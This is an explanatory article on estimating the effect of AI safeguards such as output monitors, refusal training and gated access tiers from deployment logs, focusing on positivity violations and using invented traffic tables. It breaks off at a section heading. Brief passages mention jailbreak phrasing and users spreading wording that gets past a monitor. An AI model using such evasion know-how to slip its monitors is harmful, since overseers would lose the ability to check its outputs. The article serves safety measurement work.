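# Estimating a Safeguard's Effect from Deployment Logs When Some User Groups Never Received It

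## What does it mean to estimate a safeguard's effect from deployment logs?

AI developers use safeguards such as training a model to decline dangerous requests, checking its answers before users see them, and restricting what minors can do. A developer can measure how much harm a safeguard prevents by running a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets it. Often, though, the developer has only logs of ordinary use, and compares conversations that had the safeguard with conversations that did not. Causal inference is the branch of statistics used to determine when such a comparison measures the safeguard's effect and when it mostly reflects existing differences between the two groups of users.

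Estimating a safeguard's effect from deployment logs requires conversations with the safeguard and conversations without it. Sometimes a whole group of users never had the safeguard, perhaps because a contract exempts them, so the logs contain nothing about how that group would have fared with it.

### Reading an effect off a log

A deployment log records who used a system, what they asked, which safeguards were on and what it produced. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using another model to grade them for misbehaviour. The sample was large, but it left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, traffic from outside software (the API) and the coding agent Codex, so the resulting rates describe only the users who remained.

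Developers already use deployment logs to judge safety measures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses falling short of the company's standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in recent production traffic. This causal claim holds only if the drop came from the update, and not from a change over the same weeks in who was writing or in what else the company had adjusted. Such changes are a practical concern. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, and they warn that updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) confound the comparison. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*,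 advise against any causal claim from logs without an experimental or near-experimental design. This seems right as a default, though one log can contain a clean experiment for some users, a doubtful comparison for others and no comparison for the rest.

### An invented month of traffic

Suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month. It has an output monitor, a second model that reads each draft answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. A conversation counts as harmful if a harmful answer reaches the user. A separate grader decides this afterwards, in the same way for monitored and unmonitored conversations.

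The service has three groups of users. Group A is consumers, and the service turns on the monitor for a random half of their conversations. Group B is developers, who have to opt in, and 2% of their conversations come from developers who did. Group C is firms whose contracts exempt them from monitoring.

| Group | Conversations | Monitored | Unmonitored | Harm rate, monitored | Harm rate, unmonitored |
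|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, consumers | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| B, developers | 300,000 | 6,000 | 294,000 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| C, exempt firms | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | no data | 1.0% |

For now these rates count as exact, to keep sampling error out of the way. (It would not be negligible. B's monitored rate rests on 90 harmful conversations.)

### Two outcomes for every conversation

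Let T be 1 if the monitor ran in a conversation and 0 if it did not. Each conversation has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the monitor and Y(0) without it, where 1 means harm and 0 means none. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended the approach to other kinds of data. If Y(0) is 1 and Y(1) is 0, the monitor prevents a harm. If both are 1, the harm occurs despite the monitor. The reverse case, Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, is odd but possible, because a user whose first answer was blocked might rephrase and end up with something worse.

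The monitor's effect on one conversation is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the monitor minus the outcome without it. Logs record only one of these outcomes, because each conversation either had the monitor or did not. If a user asked the same question unmonitored in May and monitored in June, the two conversations are still separate units, each with one outcome missing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) makes the same point about one person at two times, using the example of a headache and an aspirin. Comparing the two conversations gives the monitor's effect in June only if the unmonitored outcome would have stayed the same from May to June, which nobody can check.

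Averages are more tractable. Three of them matter here, and all three are estimands, meaning exact statements of the quantity to estimate and the population over which to average it:

- The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all conversations. It compares monitoring everyone with monitoring no one.
- The effect on the treated is the same mean over the conversations that had the monitor, E(Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1). It measures what the monitor has been doing where it runs.
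- The effect on the untreated, E(Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 0), is what the service would gain by extending the monitor to every conversation that lacked it.

A negative value means less harm. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, stress that a study must specify which of these effects it aims to estimate, because they can differ substantially in size and in how prone they are to bias.

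The missing outcomes are usually estimated from similar conversations. Covariates are the recorded features that define similarity, and they must be fixed before treatment. The topic of a user's first message can be a covariate, but the length of the conversation cannot, because a blocked answer may shorten it. In the invented month, the only covariate is the user's group. The propensity score is the probability of receiving the safeguard given the covariates, which is 0.5 in group A, 0.02 in group B and 0 in group C.

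In a real study similar to this one, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used richer covariates to estimate from public chat logs how a refusal affects users' willingness to continue. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a near-identical one. The covariates were 1,024 numbers encoding the content of the first message, plus a score for how risky it was. The estimand was the effect on the treated, which is how much less often users whom the model refused sent another message than they would have if it had answered.

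### When a difference counts as an effect

Differences in a log can be interpreted as effects under four assumptions. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) state these assumptions in *Knowing When to Intervene* for an experiment on AI agents. In the experiment, a coin flip decides whether each proposed tool call (a request to act through other software, such as cancelling an order) is reviewed before it runs.

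Consistency requires a well-defined treatment, so that each conversation has a single outcome "with the monitor". If the service lowered the monitor's blocking threshold halfway through the month, the log would record two different monitors under one name. Real treatments are rarely uniform. The refusals in Kireyev's data differ in wording and length, and on one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced continued use by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. An estimate that pools them is still meaningful, but it describes the mixture of refusals that this model happened to produce. Similarly, an estimate that pools different versions of a monitor would describe the mixture in the log, and the exempt firms might well negotiate a different version from the one consumers get.

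Another problem is confounding, where something influences both who gets the safeguard and how much harm they would meet without it. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is that among conversations with the same covariates, having the safeguard is unrelated to the potential outcomes. This holds by design in group A, as it does for Sawarni and colleagues, because the safeguard was assigned at random. It is doubtful in group B, where developers who volunteer for monitoring may be more careful than others. If their harm rate without the monitor would have been 2.0%, against 3.0% for developers in general, then the monitor lowered it to 1.5%, an effect of −0.5 points, while the comparison in the table gives −1.5. If they instead opted in after something had gone badly wrong, their rate without the monitor might have been 4.0%, and the table would understate the effect.

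We cannot tell which from the log. Ding calls the assumption fundamentally untestable because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. An analyst can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to overturn the result. In Kireyev's study, one possible confounder is a jailbreak phrase (wording meant to trick the model) that affects the model's response but is missing from the covariates. For six of the 13 model-and-dataset combinations with precise estimates, a hidden factor would have had to multiply the odds of refusal between matched conversations more than threefold to overturn the result. Those six results are therefore less vulnerable to hidden confounding than the other seven. As a simplification, the arithmetic below treats group B's opt-in as unconfounded in order to isolate the problem with group C.

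The no-interference assumption is that one conversation's outcome does not depend on whether other conversations had the safeguard. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that users of a language model may not be independent, because they learn from each other and because the model's response to one person may draw on its conversations with others. For example, a user who finds a phrasing that gets past the monitor and posts it online can change other people's outcomes.

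A safeguard's effect can also spread less visibly, through shared training data, and the best evidence of this comes from recommender systems. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes experiments in which the behaviour of treated users becomes training data for the algorithm serving untreated users, a distortion known as "symbiosis bias". *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) raises the same concern about a field experiment on a platform that pools its users' data, where treating only 10% of users reduced the problem but did not remove it. The same distortion would arise with a monitor if the service retrained its model on the answers the monitor blocked. Unmonitored conversations would then become safer too, so comparing them with monitored ones would understate the monitor's effect. The invented service does not retrain its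 model during the month.

Finally, positivity requires every kind of conversation to have had some chance of running with the monitor and some chance of running without it, but C's contracts rule out the monitor.

### The raw comparison

The quickest way to use the log is to ignore the groups and compare all monitored conversations with all unmonitored ones. Of the 306,000 monitored conversations, 2,490 were harmful (2,400 in A and 90 in B), a rate of 0.81%. Of the 694,000 unmonitored conversations, 15,820 were harmful (6,000 in A, 8,820 in B and 1,000 in C), a rate of 2.28%. The difference, monitored minus unmonitored, is −1.47 percentage points.

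The adjusted calculation compares like with like. Within each group it subtracts the unmonitored rate from the monitored one, then weights the differences by each group's share of all traffic:

τ = Σ P(X = x) × ( E(Y | T = 1, X = x) − E(Y | T = 0, X = x) ), summed over the groups x.

Group A contributes 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.72 and group B contributes 0.3 × (−1.5) = −0.45. Group C has no monitored rate to put into the formula, so its effect has to stay as an unknown, τ_C, with a weight of 0.1. The average treatment effect is therefore −1.17 + 0.1 × τ_C points. The other two estimands follow from the same group effects with different weights:

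| Estimand | Conversations averaged over | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 1,000,000 | −1.17 + 0.100 × τ_C |
| Effect on the treated | 306,000 | −1.21 |
| Effect on the untreated | 694,000 | −1.15 + 0.144 × τ_C |

The raw figure matches none of these because the monitored and unmonitored conversations come from different mixes of users. Consumers make up 98% of the monitored conversations and 43% of the unmonitored ones. Developers, who have the highest harm rate, make up 2% and 42%. Part of the raw difference therefore reflects the monitor having run mostly on safer traffic. Ding's textbook shows that the raw difference equals the effect on the treated plus a selection bias, which is the difference in Y(0) between the treated and the untreated. Without the monitor, the monitored conversations would have had a harm rate of 2.02%, against 2.28% for the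 rest, so the selection bias is −0.26 percentage points. Adding this to the effect on the treated, −1.21 points, gives the raw difference of −1.47 points.

The raw figure would match the average effect only if τ_C were about −2.96 points. Group C's harm rate is only 1.0% to begin with, so the safeguard could lower it by at most 1 point.

In real logs the error can be far larger. For Koala-13b, an open chat model, Kireyev found that users whom the model refused were 21 points less likely to continue. Adjustment shrank this difference to 3 points, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero. Refusals cluster on risky prompts, and people who send those prompts tend to leave early regardless of the reply. The same adjustment changed the estimate much less for the older GPT-4 versions, so the size of a raw comparison's error is hard to guess without adjusting.

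### The term that adjustment cannot supply

Adjustment corrects for the mixing of A and B, but it cannot estimate the monitor's effect on C. The log contains data on C's harm rate only without the monitor. Another year of the same log would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but would still provide no data on C's harm rate with the monitor. In causal inference terms, τ_C is not identified, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine it.

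Estimating the effect in C from the other groups is difficult. Applying the consumers' drop of 1.2 points to C would give an impossible harm rate of −0.2%. Applying proportions gives possible values. The monitor removed 60% of the harm in A and 50% in B, which would put τ_C at −0.6 or −0.5 points. But a monitor built around consumer chat may miss what goes wrong in a firm's long technical documents, and the log contains no conversations that could show whether it does.

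How much an error in τ_C matters depends on the question. In the average over everyone, a full point of error in τ_C shifts the answer by a tenth of a point. A service could tolerate that when deciding whether to run the monitor at all, but it needs τ_C itself to decide whether to end the firms' exemption. The analyst can change the estimand to exclude τ_C, work out the range τ_C must lie in, estimate it with a model whose uncertainty grows as comparisons become scarce, or persuade some of the exempt firms to switch the monitor on.

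## What does positivity require, and in what ways does it fail?

Positivity fails in group C, where contracts ruled out the monitor. It holds in group B, but the comparison there is fragile because only 2% of conversations were monitored. A stricter form of the condition addresses this problem.

Write e(x) for the propensity score, P(T = 1 | X = x). Positivity requires

0 < e(x) < 1 for every x that occurs in the target population.

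Estimating the average effect requires both inequalities in this condition, but D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the effect on the treated requires only e(x) < 1. Every monitored conversation must have unmonitored counterparts. C has no monitored conversations to match, so τ_C did not appear in the effect on the treated, −1.21 points.

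The strict form also requires a floor, a fixed number η > 0 such that η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for every x. With a handful of groups, the two forms are equivalent, because η can be the smallest distance between any group's propensity and 0 or 1 (0.02, leaving C aside). The forms can differ when a covariate is continuous. Suppose the service monitored accounts less as their trust score rose, with a probability that approached zero but never reached it. Positivity would hold because every conversation would have some chance of running with the monitor, but the strict form would fail because the probability would eventually fall below any fixed η.

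The floor matters for precision. Without assuming a particular shape for the outcomes, no standard estimator can have a large-sample variance below 1/n times the average of

Var(Y(1) | X) / e(X) + Var(Y(0) | X) / (1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)²,

where n is the number of conversations and τ(X) is the effect among conversations with covariates X. A propensity of 0.02 multiplies the first term by 50, and with no floor the average can be infinite. The strict form is also more demanding than it looks. If a single covariate follows a bell curve in each arm, D'Amour and colleagues show that strict positivity forces the two curves to be identical. Otherwise, somewhere far out in the tails, one arm vastly outnumbers the other.

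### Where a zero breaks the formula

The adjustment formula gets from potential outcomes to the log in three steps, which Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out. For outcomes with the monitor, they are:

1. E(Y(1)) = Σ E(Y(1) | X = x) × P(X = x). This splits the average by group and always holds.
2. E(Y(1)) = Σ E(Y(1) | T = 1, X = x) × P(X = x). This lets the monitored conversations in each group stand in for the whole group, and it needs both no unmeasured confounding and positivity.
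3. E(Y(1)) = Σ E(Y | T = 1, X = x) × P(X = x). This replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, which consistency allows.

For C, the second step requires the average of Y(1) over C's monitored conversations. C has none, so the average is zero divided by zero. Assuming no confounding does not help, because that assumption already holds trivially in C, where T never varies and so cannot be related to anything. A service that applied its safeguard by a fixed rule based on recorded covariates would satisfy the assumption but violate positivity everywhere.

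The first step still makes sense for C. The quantity E(Y(1) | X = C) is the harm rate the firms would have with the monitor running, and a firm could find out its own rate by switching the monitor on. This is not true of every group that never had the monitor. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that when a unit is certain to go untreated, its outcome under treatment may not be well defined. For example, if some customers used the service only to turn documents into lists of numbers, the monitor would have no text answer to read, and their harm rate "with the monitor" would have no clear meaning.

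Analysts often extrapolate, without noticing, to groups that never received the treatment. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) gives the example of a programme that only tertiary (specialist) hospitals used. The estimate from those hospitals is also correct for all hospitals if, by luck, the programme works equally well in the others.

### Structural and practical violations

An empty cell can come from a rule or from a shortage of data. In a structural (or deterministic) violation of positivity, one treatment state has zero probability for some kind of case. *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2021) gives the example of a drug that doctors must not give to certain patients. In a practical (or stochastic, or random) violation, both states are possible but one is rare or absent in the sample. The same paper's example is a sample too small to include everyone who might have taken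 the drug. Zivich and colleagues describe structural violations as a problem of identification, which more data of the same sort cannot fix, and practical violations as a problem of estimation, which more data can reduce.

Which kind a gap is can't be determined from the data alone. Zivich and colleagues show this with a small table in which all 15 people with one combination of covariates took the treatment. The table is consistent with a population where such people had no alternative, but also with one where each had a 1% chance of going untreated, since there would still be an 86% chance that all 15 would take the treatment.

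C's 100,000 unmonitored conversations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each contract covers a whole firm. If chance had decided separately for each conversation, a count of zero would put the probability of monitoring below about 0.003%. If the traffic came from 40 firms, however, there were only 40 decisions, and zero out of 40 is compatible with a probability as high as 7%. C's violation is structural because of what the contracts say, and their text is not in the log.

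Rules of this kind are common in medicine. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, notes that patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. Dates can act as rules too. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compared two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod. Including patients from before fingolimod became available moved the result further from the main analysis than any other choice the study examined. An analyst makes the same mistake by pooling a safeguard's logs from before and after its launch and treating the earlier users as if they could have received it.

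Group B's violation seems practical, since any developer can opt in and 6,000 conversations were monitored. Whether that is enough depends on how finely the covariates divide the group. Suppose the analyst sorts B's 300,000 conversations by language, topic and type of account into 10,000 kinds of 30 conversations each. If the monitored 2% were spread at random, 55% of those kinds would contain no monitored conversations. B could also contain a structural violation. If developers on an old version of the interface had no opt-in setting, their propensity would be zero, but B's 2% average would not reveal this.

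### What estimators return

Weighting is a common alternative to the group-by-group calculation. It counts each monitored conversation 1/e(X) times, so that monitored conversations also represent similar ones that went unmonitored. The smaller the propensity, the larger the weight. The weight is 2 in A and 50 in B, so one harmful conversation among the 6,000 in B counts as 50.

This makes the sample much less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each conversation's weight. It estimates how many equally weighted conversations would give the same precision. The monitored arm contains 306,000 conversations, but its effective sample size is 900,000² / 16,200,000, or 50,000.

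With sampling error included, and treating conversations as independent, the identified part of the average effect is −1.17 points, plus or minus about 0.10 at 95% confidence. B has 30% of the traffic but accounts for about 87% of the sampling variance, and nearly all of that share comes from its 6,000 monitored conversations. Doubling the number of monitored developer conversations would reduce the variance by about 42%, compared with about 6% for doubling the consumer data.

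The error bars show B's problem but not C's. In C, each method fills in a harm rate for monitored conversations that never took place, and the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in that guess. The two regressions below have a separate baseline for each group and a single monitor effect across all groups. That effect is a change in percentage points in the linear regression and a multiplier on the odds of harm, p / (1 − p), in the logistic regression.

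| Method | Implied harm rate in C with the monitor | Implied τ_C, in points | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised weighting | 0% | −1.00 | −1.27 |
| Normalised weighting | 1.03% | +0.03 | −1.17 |
| Linear regression | −0.21% | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| Logistic regression | 0.40% | −0.60 | −1.31 |

Unnormalised weighting divides the weighted count of harms by all 1,000,000 conversations. C adds 100,000 to the denominator and nothing to the monitored harms, which amounts to assuming that the monitor would remove all harm in C. Normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights, which is 900,000 in the monitored arm, and so gives C the average monitored rate of A and B. That rate is 1.03%, close to C's unmonitored rate of 1.0%, so C's implied effect is nearly zero and the estimate is −1.17 by coincidence. If C's unmonitored rate had been 3%, the same method would have produced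 an estimated drop of about 2 points in C, with no evidence for it.

The linear regression applies the same effect to every group and gives C a negative harm rate. The logistic regression avoids impossible rates, but its estimate of −0.60 depends on the assumption that the monitor multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.40 in every group. In both models, A largely determines the shared effect because it has far more monitored conversations. B's estimated effect therefore moves from the −1.5 points in its own comparison to −1.21 in the linear model and −1.78 in the logistic one.

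Another defect of unnormalised weighting is that adding a constant to every outcome can change the estimated effect, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* proves in general. If we count safe conversations here instead of harmful ones, the same weights put the share of safe conversations at 89.1% with the monitor and 97.8% without it, as if the monitor had made the service 8.7 points less safe. In the textbook's real example, on whether school meals affect children's body mass index, unnormalised weighting gives −1.52, normalised weighting −0.16 and regression −0.02. Raising estimated propensities below 0.1 to 0.1, and lowering those above 0.9 to 0.9, changes the unnormalised figure to −0.71.

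Capping propensities like this, known as truncation, is a popular fix because it limits the largest weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a simulation study of weighting in survival analysis, cautions that truncation may reduce variability but increase bias. In the invented month, the same limits of 0.1 and 0.9 would lower the weight of B's monitored conversations from 50 to 10 and shift the normalised estimate from −1.17 to −1.34. The estimate would move back towards the raw comparison of −1.47 because developers would again be underrepresented in the monitored arm.

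Doubly robust estimators, which combine a regression with weighting, are consistent if either of the two models is correct. This protection is lost for C because the weighting part corrects the regression using its errors on monitored conversations, and C has none. The estimate for C is therefore just the regression's prediction. Choosing a better method does not help much with thin overlap either. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026) compared methods in simulations where each had the correct model, and almost all of them still performed poorly when overlap was low. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) add in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* that sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance, so a narrow interval does not prove that overlap is adequate.

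### More covariates, less overlap

In group B, developers who volunteer for monitoring may be more careful than others, which would confound the estimate of the safeguard's effect. Recording more about each developer, such as account age, topic and past incidents, can reduce this confounding. But the added information also makes it easier to predict who opted in, and positivity requires that opting in not be fully predictable.

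The number of combinations to observe grows quickly as covariates are added. In *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, Hofstede (2026) gives the example of a study of a social benefit with seven ordinary covariates, such as income in three bands and age in five. Observing every combination with and without the benefit would take at least 8,640 people. D'Amour and colleagues prove a stronger limit that applies to the population itself, so no amount of data would remove it.

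Their theorem limits how different the two arms can be on average. Suppose half the conversations are treated and strict positivity holds with floor η. Suppose also, to keep the formula short, that the p covariates are independent within each arm and each has a standard deviation of 1. Then the average gap between the arms' covariate means can be at most

√( 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ) / √p.

With a floor of 0.1, the numerator is about 2.67. Ten covariates may differ between the arms by up to 0.84 standard deviations on average, and 100 covariates by up to 0.27. With 1,024 covariates, the number Kireyev used to encode a user's first message, the limit is 0.08. If every covariate differs by only 0.2 standard deviations, a floor of 0.1 is impossible with more than 177 covariates, because each one helps a little to predict who was treated and together they predict it almost perfectly.

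When covariates are strongly correlated, each new one mostly repeats information in the others, so the limit tightens more slowly or not at all. The numbers that encode a text are correlated to some degree, so 0.08 is an illustration, not an estimate of the limit for any particular study.

An analyst can avoid the theorem's limits by making an assumption about either treatment or outcomes. If treatment depends on only a few covariates or on some simple hidden factor, overlap in those covariates or that factor is enough, provided that adjusting for them alone removes the confounding. For outcomes, *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows that adjusting for a short summary r(X), such as a predicted risk of harm, suffices if both potential outcomes depend on the covariates only through r(X). Overlap in a single risk score is much easier to achieve than overlap in a thousand covariates.

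### Logs whose covariates are text

In deployment logs, the richest covariate is usually what the user wrote. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) shows that adjusting for all of that text can reduce existing overlap. In its simulation, treatment depends on one hidden factor, and the two arms overlap well on it. When the simulation maps that factor into a large set of text-like features, the arms separate and some weights become extreme. The paper calls this an "observational-level positivity violation". The effect remains identified, but irrelevant words make it hard to estimate.

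*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) examines an extreme case in which the treatment is a property of the text, such as whether an email is polite. The full text determines the treatment, so the propensity given that text is always 0 or 1. The same problem arises with a safeguard when a classifier reads the message and decides whether to switch the safeguard on.

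They discard the part of the text that reveals the treatment but does not otherwise bear on the outcome. They first train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, separately for treated and untreated texts. This reduces each text to two numbers, its predicted outcome with treatment and its predicted outcome without. They then estimate the propensity from those two numbers alone, so two emails with the same pair of predictions get the same estimated propensity, even if they read very differently. Finally, they use the propensity and the predictions in a doubly robust estimator.

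The method rests on several assumptions:

- The text contains every common cause of treatment and outcome, and readers perceive the property (say, politeness) as the writer intended it.
- Once the treatment-only wording is gone, both treatment states remain possible, with propensities bounded away from 0 and 1.
- The errors of the outcome predictions shrink faster than n to the power −1/4 as the sample grows. That is slower than other approaches demand, but language models do not guarantee it.

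The estimand is also narrower than the average effect. It is the property's direct effect among texts that have it, holding the rest of the text fixed.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so that they knew the true effect. Intervals from a simpler method, which used only the outcome predictions, contained the true effect in at most 2% of repetitions. The two-stage intervals contained it in 57% to 87%, depending on the setting. That is a large improvement but still short of the intended 95%, so an analyst who treated them as 95% intervals would be overconfident.

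The second assumption is hard to meet when a risk classifier switches the safeguard on. The classifier's builders look for features of a message that predict harm, so little of what triggers it is irrelevant to the outcome and can be discarded. The lack of overlap is therefore real. The invented firms raise a different problem. The model would learn to predict outcomes with the monitor from A's and B's conversations only, but it would still produce a prediction for each of C's. C's conversations could then appear to overlap with the rest, although no one has observed a monitored conversation from an exempt firm.

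### Does the group label belong among the covariates?

C has a propensity of zero only because the analyst recorded which group each conversation came from, so leaving out that label removes the zero. Petersen and colleagues list restricting the covariates as an accepted response to positivity violations. They describe it as a tradeoff between staying close to the original question and being able to answer it.

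Merging A and C gives a group of 700,000 conversations, of which 300,000 had the monitor. The propensity is then 43%, and every overlap check would pass. The merged group's harm rate is 0.8% with the monitor and 1.75% without, a difference of −0.95 points, so the estimated average effect is 0.7 × (−0.95) + 0.3 × (−1.5) = −1.115 points. But the identified part is −1.17 points, so this estimate is correct only if the monitor raises the firms' harm rate by 0.55 points, which nobody meant to assume.

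Dropping the label assumes that, among conversations alike on the remaining covariates, exempt firms would have the same average outcome as everyone else, both without the monitor and with it. The analyst can use the log to check the assumption about outcomes without the monitor. Unmonitored conversations are harmful 1.0% of the time in C and 2.0% of the time in A, so merging the two was wrong. If the analyst recorded topics, the gap might vanish within each topic, which would make dropping the label more credible. Outcomes with the monitor could still differ, because it may handle a firm's documents badly even when firms and consumers face the same risk without it.

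The reason for the exemption helps show whether the exemption label is related to harm. If the exempt firms simply signed before the monitor existed, the label may have little to do with harm. D'Amour and colleagues recommend removing covariates that predict treatment but carry no information about outcomes, because they destroy overlap without reducing confounding. If firms negotiated the exemption because a monitor might flag their work as dangerous, as it might a security company's, the label carries information about harm that the comparison needs.

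As a compromise, an analyst can keep the label when estimating outcomes without the monitor, where the log has data on C, and drop it only when predicting the monitor's effect. This avoids the error from merging the unmonitored rates. It still requires the monitor's effect to carry over from one group to another, either in points or in proportion. Carrying it over in points gave an impossible effect for C, and carrying it over in proportion gave −0.5 or −0.6 points.

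### Diagnostics and their blind spots

*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a scoping review, found that 54 of 79 studies did not mention positivity.

The most common check is a plot of estimated propensities in each arm. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) includes one for a study of people who quit smoking, where the scores run from 0.044 to 0.759 and the curves for quitters and non-quitters nearly coincide. The paper cautions that good overlap in the plot concerns the sample and the fitted model and does not rule out a structural violation, and that poor overlap does not establish one. In the invented month, a histogram with bars 0.05 wide would put B at 0.02 and C at 0 in the same bar, so it could not distinguish B, which needs more data, from C, which no amount of data can help.

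The fitted model also distorts the propensities. A logistic regression never returns a propensity of exactly zero, so it would give C a small positive one. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to their small table. When each final branch had to hold at least ten people, the forest gave usable propensities, similar to those from a logistic regression. With the same people but a minimum of five, it could return a propensity of zero, which would make the weights infinite.

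A classifier offers a related test. D'Amour and colleagues show that if strict positivity holds with floor η, no classifier can tell treated from untreated cases with accuracy above 1 − η. High accuracy is therefore a warning sign, but positivity can fail even when accuracy is low. In the invented month, the best possible classifier using the group labels is right 50% of the time in A, 98% in B and 100% in C. Its overall accuracy is only 69%, even though positivity fails completely in C, which makes up a tenth of the traffic.

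Decision trees are better at locating where positivity fails. They split the data by covariates to find groups where nearly everyone, or nearly no one, received the treatment, and they describe each group with a readable rule, such as "account type: exempt firm". As with the forest, the analyst must choose the minimum group size and how extreme a group's propensity must be to count as a violation. A tree can only split on recorded covariates, so it would miss C if the label were absent, and it does not show why a group's propensity is extreme.

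Effective sample size is a single number that is easy to report. In the monitored arm it was 50,000, which is a reasonable sign of a problem with B. It doesn't reflect C, whose conversations get no weight in that arm, and it would still be 50,000 if C grew to ten million conversations. Hofstede objects to the usual formula for a different reason: it depends only on the weights and ignores how outcomes would vary in a randomised experiment. Hofstede proposes a version that compares the weighted estimate with such an experiment, but this version also fails when overlap is very poor. If the two arms share no covariate values, every treated case has a propensity of 1 and every untreated case a propensity of 0, so all the weights equal 1 and the effective sample size for unnormalised weighting equals the full sample. In Hofstede's simulations it fell as the arms began to separate, as it should,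 but rose again as they moved further apart.

Other methods need more from the analyst. Petersen and colleagues simulate new data from the fitted models and measure how far the estimator's result is from the known answer. Hofstede notes that this takes a lot of computation and gives an optimistic estimate of the bias. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, count how many observations effectively contribute to an estimate, which also works for treatments given in varying amounts. Their method uses kernel density estimation, which smooths the data to estimate how densely observations lie around each point. Hofstede objects that the choice of kernel (the smoothing function) is arbitrary.

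All of these diagnostics rely on the log, which cannot show whether a group went without the monitor because of a rule or by chance. To find out, someone has to read the contracts and the settings that control the monitor, and list who could have had it and since when. In the invented service, that list would show that C's zero is structural before anyone fitted a model, and it might also identify the developers in B whose old interface has no opt-in setting.

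## Does positivity hold for the users of deployed AI systems?

Positivity rarely holds for the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic documented in 2025 and 2026. Most of these safeguards follow a rule, such as applying to every account that seems to belong to a minor. A rule gives everyone it covers a propensity of exactly 0 or 1, as the contracts did in group C. Randomised tests avoid this problem, and safeguards that customers choose for themselves partly avoid it. Unlike the invented month, real logs can also lack outcomes even for people who had the safeguard, because some agreements stop the developer from keeping a customer's conversations.

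### Safeguards built into the model

Safety training changes the model itself, so it reaches every user at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one example, called safe-completions. OpenAI trained its earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the request, but it trained the GPT-5 models to give as much help as its safety policy allows. A question on a dangerous topic might then get a general answer without the risky details. Every GPT-5 conversation therefore has a propensity of 1, and the log has no record of how GPT-5 would have behaved without this training. This violation of positivity is just as structural as the one in group C, where the missing outcome is the one with the safeguard.

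OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, with its predecessor o3, which had the older refusal training. Data exist for both models, but they differ in much more than their refusal training, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing one model with the other. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments internally. These can isolate the effect of the training method, because a developer can train two models that differ only in that method, but the evidence then comes from the experiment rather than the deployment log.

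### One model, different customers

Anthropic sells one model under two names, with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Because only the safeguards differ, comparing the two seems ideal at first.

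The trouble is that the customers differ too. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described three kinds of access, the last of them still in preparation:

| Customers | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General users | On | On |
| Approved cyber defenders | Off | On |
| Approved biology researchers | On | Off |

A group with the safeguard on has a propensity of 1, and a group with it off has a propensity of 0. In a log for the cybersecurity safeguards, every general user would have them and no approved defender would. The log from the invented month could still identify the effect on the treated, because groups A and B had conversations with and without the safeguard. This log can't identify the effect on the treated, the effect on the untreated, or the average effect.

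If an analyst dropped approval status from the covariates and compared all cybersecurity conversations directly, they would be comparing the general public with organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Suppose that, without safeguards, 2% of the public's cybersecurity conversations and 0.2% of the vetted organisations' would end in a harmful answer, and that the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm among the public. The harm rate in the log would then be 0.4% with the safeguards and 0.2% without them. The safeguards would seem to double the rate of harm, although they had lowered it by 1.6 percentage points for the public.

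An analyst probably cannot safely ignore approval status, because Anthropic grants it based on who the customer is and what work they do. An organisation that used Fable before approval and Mythos afterwards would have conversations with both, but from different months and perhaps different projects.

### Safeguards that a classifier switches on

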